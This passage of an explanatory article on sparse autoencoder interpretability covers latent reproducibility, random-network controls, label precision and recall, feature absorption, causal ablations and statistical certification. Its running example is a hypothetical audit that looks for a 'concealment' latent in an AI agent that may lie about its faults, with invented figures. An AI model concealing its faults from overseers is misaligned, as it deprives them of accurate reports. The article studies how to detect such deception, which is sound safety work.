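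This should reassure a safety team only a little, because the subspace that recurs is large. The unstable latents in GPT-2 effectively span about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, so knowing that "concealment" lies somewhere in that subspace would hardly narrow the search. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that their example shows one possible mechanism, which may not account for every unstable latent.

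### What an unmatched latent shows

An unmatched latent can still be meaningful. One of Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted well where the latent was active, scoring 0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the latent's similarity to its counterpart in the other SAE was only 0.10. The second SAE may have missed the concept or spread it over several latents. If the "concealment" latent has no match, the team should check whether a small group of latents in the new SAE picks out the same transcripts. The lack of a match still means that the team can't assume every training run would find this direction, and that searching with one SAE will miss some concepts.

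A match shows that the latent doesn't depend on the seed. The latent can still be wrong, because all the runs share a training objective, a text collection and a design, and therefore their biases. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 1,000 known features. TopK SAEs recovered 85% of the features. ReLU SAEs, the most reproducible type in the table above, recovered none at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and their best matches had an average similarity of only 0.205. Better tuning might have improved the ReLU result, but the result shows why agreement between runs can't replace a test of correctness.

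Hu and colleagues prove that SAEs with activation thresholds can identify a network's basic units under certain conditions, and they report stability above 98% for their own design. Here, "stability" measures whether the directions within one dictionary are distinct enough to tell apart, and it doesn't involve a second training run.

### Why several dictionaries fit equally well

When a larger SAE is trained, a broad latent from a smaller one can be replaced by several narrower latents, which is called feature splitting. For example, a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Neither set of latents is wrong, but the number of base64 features we count in the network depends on the size of the SAE.

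Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find canonical units, a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tests this by moving latents between GPT-2 SAEs that range in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. Some latents from a larger SAE improved a smaller one's reconstruction when added to it, which means the smaller SAE was incomplete. For example, the 1,536-latent SAE had a latent for "make sure", while the closest latents in the 768-latent SAE had similarities of only about 0.3. Other latents made reconstruction worse unless they replaced existing ones, because the smaller SAE already represented the same information.

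The larger dictionaries were not made of simpler parts, either. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, six latents are enough, but a blue square activates two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination, it activates only one, so training for sparsity favours the nine. To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given the labels of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many latents don't break down cleanly.

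Even when an SAE's size is fixed, training can reach different solutions. Tang and colleagues assume that activations are sums of sparse features and analyse the case where features rarely occur together. In that case, reconstruction is perfect if the SAE returns each feature unchanged when it occurs alone. If there are more latents than features, many combinations of encoder and decoder achieve this, including some that contain none of the true feature directions.

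Training can also stall before it reaches a perfect reconstruction. In an example from Tang and colleagues, the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only one latent can be active at a time. If latent 1 has encoder direction (1, 1) and decoder direction (½, ½), and latent 2 is never active, both features produce the output (½, ½), each with a squared error of ½. Using latent 2 for one of the features would remove the error. But latent 2 receives no training signal because it is never active, and no small change to latent 1's encoder alone or decoder alone reduces the error. Tang and colleagues prove that such stalling points are common, and which one a run reaches can depend on where it started. Resetting inactive latents helped an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B reach a lower final loss.

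### The control with a random network

A latent that recurs and has a convincing label may still reflect the text rather than anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that matched each weight matrix's mean and variance, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had a language model label the latents. In one version they kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. They also tested the models with their own weights from before training. As a further control, they ran the trained network on noise by giving every token a new random vector each time it appeared.

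Each label's score measured how well a language model, given the label and some passages with marked tokens, could identify which passages had the right tokens marked. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was larger in the smallest models. Reconstruction scores were also often similar for trained and randomised networks. A good average label score is therefore no evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned.

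Heap and colleagues offer a reply on behalf of SAEs, which is that the latents may correctly describe structure that comes from the text. If an activation is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of properties of the text and $D$ contains their directions, multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed, but $z$ is as sparse as before, so an SAE may still recover it. Experiments with toy networks suggested that random layers preserve this structure and may sharpen it. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may learn more from trained networks, where latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens. Latents from random networks usually responded to one token or a few.

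Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-2 and found that agreement between seeds distinguishes a trained network from a random one. With a random network, few latents recurred across seeds, although many still had high label scores. This also limits the reply that the text's structure survives in a random network, because if it had survived intact, one would expect different runs to find the same latents.

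Each control answers a different question:

| Question | Control |
|---|---|
| Does the latent depend on the random start? | SAEs with new seeds and everything else unchanged |
| Does it depend on the size, sparsity or training text? | SAEs that differ in one of these |
| Did the network learn it, or is it already in the text? | An SAE for the same network with random weights |
| Did SAE training contribute anything? | An SAE for the real network whose directions stay random |
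| Would the scoring method approve of anything? | Label scores on noise |
| Does the label fit the latent? | Precision and recall on independently chosen cases |

For the audit, the team would run the original 500 transcripts through the randomised network and search its latents for the one that best separates the 50 denials from the rest. If that latent does as well as "concealment" did, the wording of the transcripts is enough to explain the result.

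### Measuring whether a label fits

Automatic labels can sound convincing but be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of latents. One latent was labelled as responding to web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label didn't activate it at all. It responded to code in the programming language Dart. Another, labelled as third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers reviewed 100 cases in which a new labelling model had scored zero because its labels disagreed with existing ones. They blamed poor existing labels for 43.5% of these cases and the new model for 27%. The overall share of bad labels is probably lower, because the review covered only cases where the labels disagreed.

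Checking a label requires examples that someone has classified without looking at the latent. Precision is the share of the latent's activations where the concept is present. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences where the latent is active. A collection containing only passages that activate the latent can be used to estimate precision but not recall, because it leaves out any passages where the concept occurs and the latent is inactive.

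The audit team already has suitable cases in its 1,000 test transcripts of denials. Suppose half are lies and half oversights, and the "concealment" latent gives these invented results:

| | Latent active | Latent inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent lied about the fault | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Agent overlooked the fault | 290 | 210 | 500 |

Recall is 400/500, or 80%, and precision is 400/690, or 58%. A latent active on every transcript would have a precision of 50%, so this one barely distinguishes lies from oversights. "Denying a fault" would be a better label. The team couldn't have discovered this from the original 500 transcripts, because it had counted every denial as concealment.

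If recall is low, either the label is too broad or the latent is unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate these explanations by leaving out the label. They show a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, ask it to write ten similar ones, and count how many activate the latent. They tested an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million latents. Among 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poorly matched passages don't explain these failures, since people judged 79% of the new passages that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating passages.

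About 6% of well-labelled latents are therefore unreliable, but Tian and colleagues had to exclude latents with too few examples in two million tokens, and these might well include a latent for concealment. They also found that larger SAEs had lower recall on average.

### How absorption lowers recall

Feature absorption, which kept the "starts with S" latent inactive on "short", is one reason for these gaps. A simple example shows why training for sparsity causes it. If the direction (1, 0) represents "starts with S" and (0, 1) represents the word "short", the activation for "short" is (1, 1), since the word has both properties. An SAE could reconstruct this activation with two latents of strength 1, for a total strength of 2. Or its "short" latent could point along (1, 1), scaled to length 1, and reconstruct the activation by itself with a strength of 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect,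 but the second is sparser, so training favours it.

*A is for Absorption* reports how this happened in Gemma 2 2B. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's was. But the "short" latent was about five times as strong on that word, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent, ablating the latent no longer had much effect on the model's spelling.

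Spelling makes a good test because anyone can check a word's first letter without an SAE. The researchers looked for tokens that a linear classifier on the activations got right but on which every latent for that letter was inactive. They counted absorption only if ablating one other latent affected the model's answer much more than ablating any of the rest, and that latent pointed partly in the classifier's direction. This misses cases where several latents absorb the letter together, so it probably underestimates absorption. They still found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. Latents in sparser SAEs tended to have high precision and low recall, while those in denser SAEs had the reverse. SAEBench later replaced the ablation step with a direct measure of each latent's contribution to the classifier's direction. *On the transferability of Sparse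 Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes this measure as more consistent across layers.

Tang and colleagues prove that absorption can arise wherever a general concept divides into narrower ones, as concealment easily does. If most of the 100 missed lies concerned refunds, and a latent labelled "refund errors" was active on them, the team should suspect that this latent had absorbed part of the direction for lying.

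Combining latents raises recall but can lower precision. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, explains that this happens because latents may catch the same true cases but make different mistakes. If ten latents each catch the same 90 lies, and each flags 10 honest transcripts that none of the others flag, each has a precision of 90%. A monitor that raises an alarm when any of them is active has a precision of 90/190, or 47%.

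### The cheapest checks for one latent

The team can check a single latent without comparing whole dictionaries. In rough order of cost:

1. Read about 30 passages on which the latent is active, drawn from the whole range of strengths instead of just the top, and correct the label.
2. Have a language model write 20 passages that fit the label and 20 that nearly fit, such as honest mistakes, and see which ones activate the latent.
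3. Have someone who hasn't seen the activations classify cases until there are 100 with the concept and 100 similar ones without it. Report all four counts. At 100 cases, a recall of 80% is uncertain by about eight points either way. Look at which other latents are active on the missed cases.
4. Train five more SAEs with new seeds and look for the latent in each, first by direction and then by whether a few latents pick out the same cases. Even if it turns up in all five, the true rate of recurrence could be as low as 55%.
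5. Train one SAE on the network with random weights and see whether its best latent does as well on the same cases.

The first three checks require no training and are enough for a team that only wants to use this latent as a detector on similar inputs. The fourth matters if the team claims that the latent is more than a product of one training run, and the fifth matters if the team claims that the network learned the concept.

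## Testing causal claims on the network itself

A latent can pass all of these checks and still have no effect on what the network does. The audit team's only causal result so far, the 0.9 drop in log-odds, comes from the spliced model. To test the agent itself, the team has to edit the agent's own activation and leave in place everything the SAE missed.

### Editing one latent and keeping the error

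The team runs the SAE on the activation, changes the strength of one latent, and decodes both the old and the new list of strengths. It then adds the difference between the two reconstructions to the original activation. The decoder's bias and all the other latents cancel, which leaves a simple formula from *From Activation to Intervention* (2026):

$$x' = x + (\gamma - 1)\,f_k\,d_k$$

Here $f_k$ is the latent's strength, $d_k$ is its decoder direction and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the team multiplies the strength. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 ablates the latent, and setting it to 1 leaves the activation unchanged. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gets the same result as $\gamma = 0$ by writing the activation as reconstruction plus error, then setting one latent to zero while holding the error fixed. To ablate several latents at once, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) subtracts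 all their contributions from the activation.

The earlier activation (3, 2, 2) shows what happens without the error. Its reconstruction was (2.04, 2.72, 2), and latent 2 contributed (0, 0, 2). Suppose one network outputs the sum of the first and third numbers, and another outputs the amount by which this sum exceeds 4, or zero if it doesn't.

| | Activation | Sum | Amount above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
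| Original | (3, 2, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Latent 2 removed, error kept | (3, 2, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Reconstruction | (2.04, 2.72, 2) | 4.04 | 0.04 |
| Reconstruction with latent 2 removed | (2.04, 2.72, 0) | 2.04 | 0 |

Removing latent 2 lowers the sum by 2. Comparing the original with the last row gives a drop of 2.96, because that row also lacks the error, which had contributed 0.96. The audit team compared two spliced runs, which gives the correct drop of 2 for the plain sum. For the other network, the same comparison gives an effect of 0.04 when the true effect is 1, because removing the error had already lowered the sum almost to the threshold of 4. Real networks contain many such thresholds.

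Suppose the team repeats its ablation with the error kept, and the log-odds of "No" fall by 0.4 on the 40 denials and by 0.1 on the 20 other transcripts. The average fall across all 60 is 0.3, a third of the fall in the spliced model.

Keeping the error can also hide an effect. If the SAE captured only part of the concept, the rest stays in the error and the network can still use it. The team could instead erase the whole direction by subtracting everything in the activation along $d_k$, whichever latents or errors it came from. Latent 4 in the earlier example has the direction (−1, 0, 0) and is inactive, so subtracting its contribution changes nothing, but erasing its direction turns (3, 2, 2) into (0, 2, 2). *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a switch from erasing directions to subtracting each latent's own contribution. Subtraction is the right test of a latent.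 Erasing comes closer to testing whether the network uses a concept, although it also removes part of any other concept that overlaps with that direction.

### Why ordinary prompts do not determine an edit's effect

Researchers usually choose which latents to edit by finding ones whose activity correlates with a behaviour, as the audit team did. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such correlations generally can't determine what an edit will do.

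Suppose two prompts produce the activations (1, 1) and (3, 1), and the outputs 2 and 6. A network that doubles the first activation fits these observations. So does a network that doubles the first activation and adds five times the amount by which the second exceeds 1. Any correlation, significance test or classifier computed from these prompts is the same for both networks. But adding 1 to the second activation leaves the first network's output unchanged and raises the other's by 5. If the five were minus five, the output would fall by 5. The observations are therefore compatible with the second activation having an effect of any size and either sign.

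More prompts don't help if the edit moves the activation in a direction in which the prompts' activations never differ. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, about 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. The figure is this high partly because they compared prompts only within groups of at most eleven that shared a task, an answer and a length. Larger groups would cover more directions, but an activation has thousands of numbers at every token position, so covering every direction would take a great many prompts.

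With access to the network, researchers can measure what the prompts leave open. The gradient lists how fast the output changes as each number in the activation changes, and one backward pass (the computation used in training) gives it for a prompt. Multiplying the edit by the gradient predicts the edit's effect:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(x)\cdot\nabla F(x)\right]$$

Here $F$ is the output, $\Delta(x)$ is the edit and the average is over prompts. Guo and colleagues compare this prediction with one based on association, made by fitting a straight line to the output across prompts and reading off the change the edit should cause. They show that the gap between the two always splits exactly into three parts. The table shows their example of each part, with the actual effects added by direct calculation.

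| Source of the gap | Activation | Output | Edit | From association | From gradient | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | Two numbers that are always equal | The second number | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit size varies with sensitivity | 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

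If the network's response to a latent is curved, the slope of a straight line between two points can differ from the slope of the curve at those points. The most familiar problem is an omitted variable. If a latent for apologies is active whenever the agent conceals something, its association with an outcome will include the effects of concealment. Ablation can also give a skewed estimate, because it removes more from prompts where the latent is strong, and the network may be unusually sensitive to the latent on those prompts.

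In the last row, association gives the right answer and the gradient doesn't, because the slope changes between 2 and 0. The three-part breakdown explains why the predictions disagree, but only real edits can show which is more accurate.

### How well gradients predicted real edits

Guo and colleagues ran those edits on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming a country's capital and simple addition. They kept the SAE error in place throughout and measured the log-probability of the right answer. When ablating a single latent had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Predictions from association were correct in only 17% to 35%.

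Those last figures are worse than chance because the association model looked only at the final token. It predicted no change whenever the latent was inactive there, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. When they averaged over all the prompt's tokens instead, these zero predictions almost disappeared. The predictions from association still had the opposite sign to those from the gradient in 16% to 54% of cases, and they were typically several times larger. The gradient therefore does have an advantage, but a smaller one than the headline comparison suggests.

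For small steering edits, the gradient's predictions were extremely accurate, while predictions from association were typically 130 to 400 times too large. The gradient's predictions were still more accurate for nearly every latent when the edit was as large as the latent's highest observed activation. At five times that size, they were off by more than half for about 65% to 74% of the latents chosen by the main discovery method.

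The latent that a discovery method ranks first can have less effect on the network's output than one ranked much lower. Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked latent changed this only to 0.353, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403 with an edit a quarter of the size. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that favoured such contrasts, so it doesn't show how common they are.

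*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* found a similar result with a different method. It compared the latents active when a model answers directly with those active when it answers after written reasoning. In cases with above-median similarity, ablating the shared latents was only 8% more likely than average to have an above-median effect.

One backward pass per transcript gives a predicted effect for every latent in the SAE. The audit team can save time by using these predictions to choose a few latents for real ablations.

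### What interventions can get wrong

Removing almost anything from an activation changes the output a little, so an ablation needs controls. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* compared removing the shared latents with removing the same number of random latents, and with removing other latents whose combined contribution had a similar length. Removing the shared latents lowered the probability of the answer, while both controls had almost no effect on it. For the audit, a drop of 0.3 in the log-odds would mean little if removing other latents of similar strength lowered them by 0.25. The team can also compare the ablation with one of the matching latent in an SAE trained from another seed, as *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) does.

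Edits can also push the network into states it never reaches by itself. Setting a latent to zero may create a combination of features that no text would produce. Setting it to its average strength is a smaller change where the latent is active, but adds a little of the concept to every token where it is inactive.

An unnatural edit can even create a false effect. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues on one such illusion, in which an edit works through a dormant pathway. Suppose one unit is 2 when the agent conceals something and 0 otherwise, but nothing later in the network uses it. A second unit controls the answer but is always 0 on the prompts studied. If a latent's direction lies halfway between the two, erasing that direction changes their values from (2, 0) to (1, −1). The answer changes because the second unit has changed, and the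 team wrongly concludes that the network was using the first. Applying the edit to each unit separately would expose the mistake.

Backup pathways cause the opposite error. Ablating a latent that matters may have no effect because another pathway compensates, as in the earlier toy network with two interchangeable units. Ablating candidate latents together, and at several layers, makes a null result more convincing.

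Successfully steering a model with a direction doesn't show that the model uses that direction without intervention. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* distinguishes an answer that depends on a concept from one that can be changed by steering with that concept. To show dependence, the team has to remove the concealment direction from the model's activations on transcripts in which the agent was already lying.

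### Accurate readings that did not give corrections

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to use a model's internal activity to correct its medical mistakes. They gave 400 patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, of which 144 involved a hazard that needed urgent attention. The model's answers flagged only 65 of the 144, but a linear classifier on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.982.

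Basu and colleagues also trained an SAE on the middle layer and found 3,695 latents associated with hazards, after correcting for the number of tests. They then set the 20 most relevant latents to their average level in the cases the model had got right, and in another run to twice that level. This corrected none of the 79 missed hazards and made none of the 65 correct answers wrong. They suggest that later layers compensated, because the same information is present in many places.

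The experiment can't distinguish that explanation from a poor SAE. The SAE was trained on only 62,662 tokens and used 1,455 latents per token on average, which is hardly sparse. The edit was also decoded through the SAE without restoring the reconstruction error. Splicing in a reconstruction normally changes at least a few answers, so it is odd that nothing changed in any condition, including the control with random latents. It helps to apply a very large edit first and confirm that the output changes at all.

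The gap between knowledge and behaviour may also be smaller than it looks. Basu and colleagues judged the model's answers by searching for keywords, and a refined search raised the share of hazards detected from 45% to 73%. The classifier's task was also easier than its score suggests, because doctors had written half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards, while most of the harmless cases were real patient messages. A classifier that could tell only which half a case came from would reach an AUC of about 0.83.

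Another method worked somewhat better. Basu and colleagues took the difference between the average activations on detected and missed hazards and added it to the activation. At strength 1 this corrected five cases and spoiled five, no better than a random direction, which corrected seven and spoiled seven. At strength 10 it corrected 19 of the 79 and spoiled 4 of the 65, but they had no random control at that strength. Testing a single strength could therefore have made the method look either useful or no better than a random direction.

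Despite these weaknesses, the study gives a good reason not to assume that what can be detected in a network can also be controlled. Basu and colleagues suggest using the classifier as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. This use doesn't require the network to respond to edits.

### How many tests an effect needs

Even a well-designed edit gives an uncertain average when tested on only 60 transcripts. Asiaee treats this as an ordinary sampling problem. Before testing, researchers specify a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. Certified Interventional Fidelity then estimates the average score over both distributions and puts an interval around it.

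The audit team might randomly sample transcripts from the deployment logs in which the agent denies a fault and the latent is active. It would then ablate the latent at the token before the answer, leaving the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place. Each transcript would score 1 if the most likely answer changes from "No" to "Yes", and 0 otherwise.

The choice of interventions can change the result substantially. Asiaee simplified a small network for recognising handwritten digits by removing half the units in one layer, then swapped some of the remaining units' values between images in both the original and simplified versions. The two versions agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Each figure measures agreement under one swap rate, so neither is the true fidelity of the simplified network.

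If the team fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that holds for any score between 0 and 1. The half-width at confidence $1-\delta$, and the number of tests needed for a half-width of $\varepsilon$, are

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} \qquad\qquad n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

At 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln(2/\delta)$ is 3.689, so a confidence interval with a half-width of 0.05 takes 3.689/0.005, or 738 tests. Halving the half-width quadruples the number of tests, and a half-width of 0.02 takes about 4,600. With 60 transcripts the half-width is 0.18, so if the observed rate is 30%, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 48%.

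This interval fails if the team keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, since each look is another chance to be misled by luck. Asiaee's solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with 95% probability. The simplest version gives the $n$-th interval only a small share of the permitted error, $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$. These shares add up to $\delta$ however long the testing continues, but the protection is expensive:

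| Half-width at 95% confidence | Tests, if fixed in advance | Tests, if checked after every one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 185 | 889 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 4,172 |
| 0.02 | 4,612 | about 31,100 |

Asiaee needed 4,172 tests to certify 95% agreement between a network and a version of it with nothing removed, even though the two agreed every time.

A method based on betting needed only 125 tests. In this method, a hypothetical gambler bets against the claim that the true agreement is 95%. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, so the gambler's money has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold. In Asiaee's version, a gambler betting the maximum gains 2.5% each time the networks agree, and $1.025^{122}$ is just over 20. About 122 agreements in a row are therefore enough to reject 95%, and lower values take even fewer. The method works best when the scores vary little. For a set of 13 attention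 heads in GPT-2, it took 357 tests to certify that they recover at least 95% of a behaviour on average, while the simpler method hadn't done so after 2,000.

Researchers can also focus on the inputs and edits most likely to reveal failures, provided they mix in ordinary samples and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. In one of Asiaee's experiments, this approach raised the number of tests needed to certify a good result from 64 to 131, so it is better suited to finding problems.

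All these intervals account only for sampling error. Asiaee states that the method doesn't show whether the chosen score captures the mechanism of interest. If the audit team ran 10,000 ablations in the spliced model, it would get a very narrow interval around the spliced model's effect, not the original network's, much as more data made O'Hagan more certain of the wrong efficiency. The interval also doesn't account for errors from a wrong label, an unnatural edit or users unlike those in the logs. It assumes independent draws, so 738 small variations on ten scenarios don't count as 738 tests.

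### Testing many latents

If the team tests thousands of latents and reports the one with the largest effect, the confidence interval for that latent will be too optimistic. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that experiments on the network don't remove this problem. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate $\delta$ by the number of latents. For 16,000 latents, $\delta$ falls from 0.05 to about 0.000003, and a half-width of 0.05 requires 2,674 tests per latent instead of 738. The total is nearly 43 million ablations, which is another reason to screen with gradients first. If the team uses the same transcripts for screening and testing, the correction must still count all 16,000 latents.

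A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported latents that have no real effect. Khera (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, combines this with repeated checking. Paired runs with and without a latent produce a running measure of evidence called an e-value. An e-value must average at most 1 when there is no effect (*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, 2026). For a single latent, a value of 20 is therefore enough to report an effect at the 5% level.

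Testing many latents requires stronger evidence for each one. Reporting $k$ latents out of $K$ at a false discovery rate of 5% requires each reported latent to have an e-value of at least $K/(0.05k)$. Khera tested 89 candidate latents in GPT-2 on a task where the model has to work out who received something, and reported six, for which the minimum e-value is about 297. Five of the six already had published interpretations that fit the task. Another method, which compares each latent's activity with that of an artificial copy, found none in the same data. Khera's procedure stays valid even when the latents' results depend on each other, which matters because related latents are often active together.

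Splitting the data gives further protection. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* chooses a latent's concept on one part of the data and judges it on another. It also compares each latent with three controls of similar average activation. The audit team could similarly choose latents on half of its scenarios and run the final ablations on the other half. Khera's test looks for latents whose removal matters, so it can miss those whose loss the network can compensate for. The network may therefore still use some of the 83 candidates the test didn't report.

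## Combining the errors into one stated uncertainty

When the audit team ablated the "concealment" latent in the agent itself, the log-odds of "No" fell by 0.40 on the 40 denials. Suppose the standard error is 0.03. A range of two standard errors either side is then 0.34 to 0.46, which is fair for a narrow claim about the effect of subtracting this one latent's contribution on transcripts like these. But the team wants to claim that the agent uses its own representation of concealment to produce the answer, and the range leaves out two sources of error in that claim. Another SAE would have given a somewhat different "concealment" direction and probably a different effect, and every SAE may miss part of the concept.

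### Internal and external discrepancy

*Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025) divides the discrepancy between a simulator and reality into internal and external parts. Researchers measure internal discrepancy by experimenting on the simulator, for instance by varying a setting they normally hold fixed or by solving the equations more accurately. External discrepancy is everything else, including the effects of processes missing from the simulator and discrepancy that researchers lacked the time or money to measure.

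Goldstein and colleagues avoid the confounding in Kennedy and O'Hagan's approach by assessing each part of the discrepancy separately, but they rely on judgement for the external part.

To measure the internal part, they take one setting $x$ of the simulator's inputs and choose $k$ perturbations, $d_1$ to $d_k$, that reflect how unsure they are about the simplifications in the simulator. They run the simulator with each perturbation and compute a bias and a variance for the output $f$:

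$$B(x) = f(x) - \bar{f}(x) \qquad\qquad V(x) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(f(x, d_i) - \bar{f}(x)\right)^2$$

Here $\bar{f}(x)$ is the average of the perturbed runs. They repeat this at other settings. If the results are similar across settings, they average them. Otherwise, they fit an emulator that predicts the bias and variance from $x$. Finally, they add a term for external discrepancy.

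Their example is a simulator of predators and prey that starts with 2,000 prey and 800 predators and keeps the birth and death rates constant. In 200 runs per setting, they varied the starting numbers with a standard deviation of 40 and let the rates drift over time. The starting numbers mattered most early on, but the drifting rates sometimes mattered more later. Because the spread differed so much between the 60 settings that an average would have been misleading, they predicted the spread with simple regressions. For everything else, they added an external discrepancy of 2% of the output.

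### The same steps for an SAE

Applying this procedure to SAEs is a proposal, not established practice. The steps would translate as follows.

| For a simulator | For an SAE |
|---|---|
| Choose perturbations | Choose new seeds, widths, sparsity levels and training texts that the team could equally well have used |
| Rerun the simulator | Train the new SAEs, find the matching latent in each and repeat the ablation on the network |
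| Compute the bias and variance | Compare the original effect with the average and measure the spread |
| Model how they vary with the inputs | Repeat for different kinds of transcript, and try to predict the spread from topic, length or reconstruction error |
| Add external discrepancy | Add a judged variance for errors that all the SAEs share and for conditions nobody tested |

Two of these steps carry over imperfectly to SAEs. The perturbations in the predator example relax a simplification, so a perturbed run may be closer to reality than the original. Changing an SAE's seed doesn't make it more realistic, so it shows how much a result depends on the seed but not how far the result is from the truth. Allowing more active latents or training on chat transcripts does relax an assumption, so a team that varies only the seed will learn less. The predator simulator also has just three numerical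 inputs, so its emulator can interpolate between settings. Transcripts don't vary along a few numerical scales like these, and a regression on topic or length would be much cruder.

### The audit's error budget

Suppose the team trains four more SAEs, each with a new seed and a different width, sparsity level or training text. It finds the "concealment" latent in each and repeats the ablation on the same 40 denials. The original effect was 0.40, and the new ones are 0.31, 0.52, 0.22 and 0.35. The average of all five is 0.36, so the original was 0.04 too high by this standard. An overestimate is unsurprising, because the team chose the original latent for its association with denials.

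The variance between the five effects is 0.0124. The team also judges that external discrepancy has a variance of 0.01, which means a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are independent, their variances add up:

| Source of error | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Which transcripts the team happened to test | 0.0009 | 0.03 |
| Differences between dictionaries | 0.0124 | 0.11 |
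| External discrepancy (judged) | 0.0100 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.0233 | 0.15 |

Two standard deviations either side of 0.36 give a range of about 0.06 to 0.66, five times as wide as the original range. Testing four times as many transcripts would reduce the total standard deviation only from 0.152 to 0.150, so the team would do better to use more dictionaries or narrow the external term.

The sampling variance needs its own row because all five ablations used the same transcripts. An unlucky choice of transcripts would shift all five effects together, so the spread between them wouldn't include this error. If each dictionary had its own transcripts, the spread would already include it.

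Five dictionaries are also too few to measure the spread well. If the effects follow a normal distribution and five values give an estimated standard deviation of 0.11, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.32. Goldstein and colleagues advise adding an allowance for this uncertainty when there are few runs.

### How much real ablation effects vary

Real spreads can be larger than the invented one. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied a model that processes signals from IceCube, a neutrino detector in Antarctic ice. They trained part of the model to predict the error in its own estimate of a neutrino's direction. One SAE latent was active on bright events with little noise, and removing it made the model predict larger errors. They repeated the removal with SAEs trained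 from four seeds, and the predicted error (on a logarithmic scale) rose by 0.310, 0.193, 0.295 and 0.612. The standard deviation of these four effects is about half their average, compared with just under a third in the audit.

Some of this variation seems to arise because the dictionaries differ in how completely a single latent captures the concept. The latent with the largest effect was also the best at detecting bright, clean events, with an AUC of 0.996, and the latent with the smallest effect was the worst, at 0.874. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues removed whole families of latents that became less active as noise increased, the effects were larger and much more consistent, ranging from 0.775 to 1.012. The audit team could likewise ablate a group of related latents in each dictionary, which would probably produce a larger effect with a narrower range.

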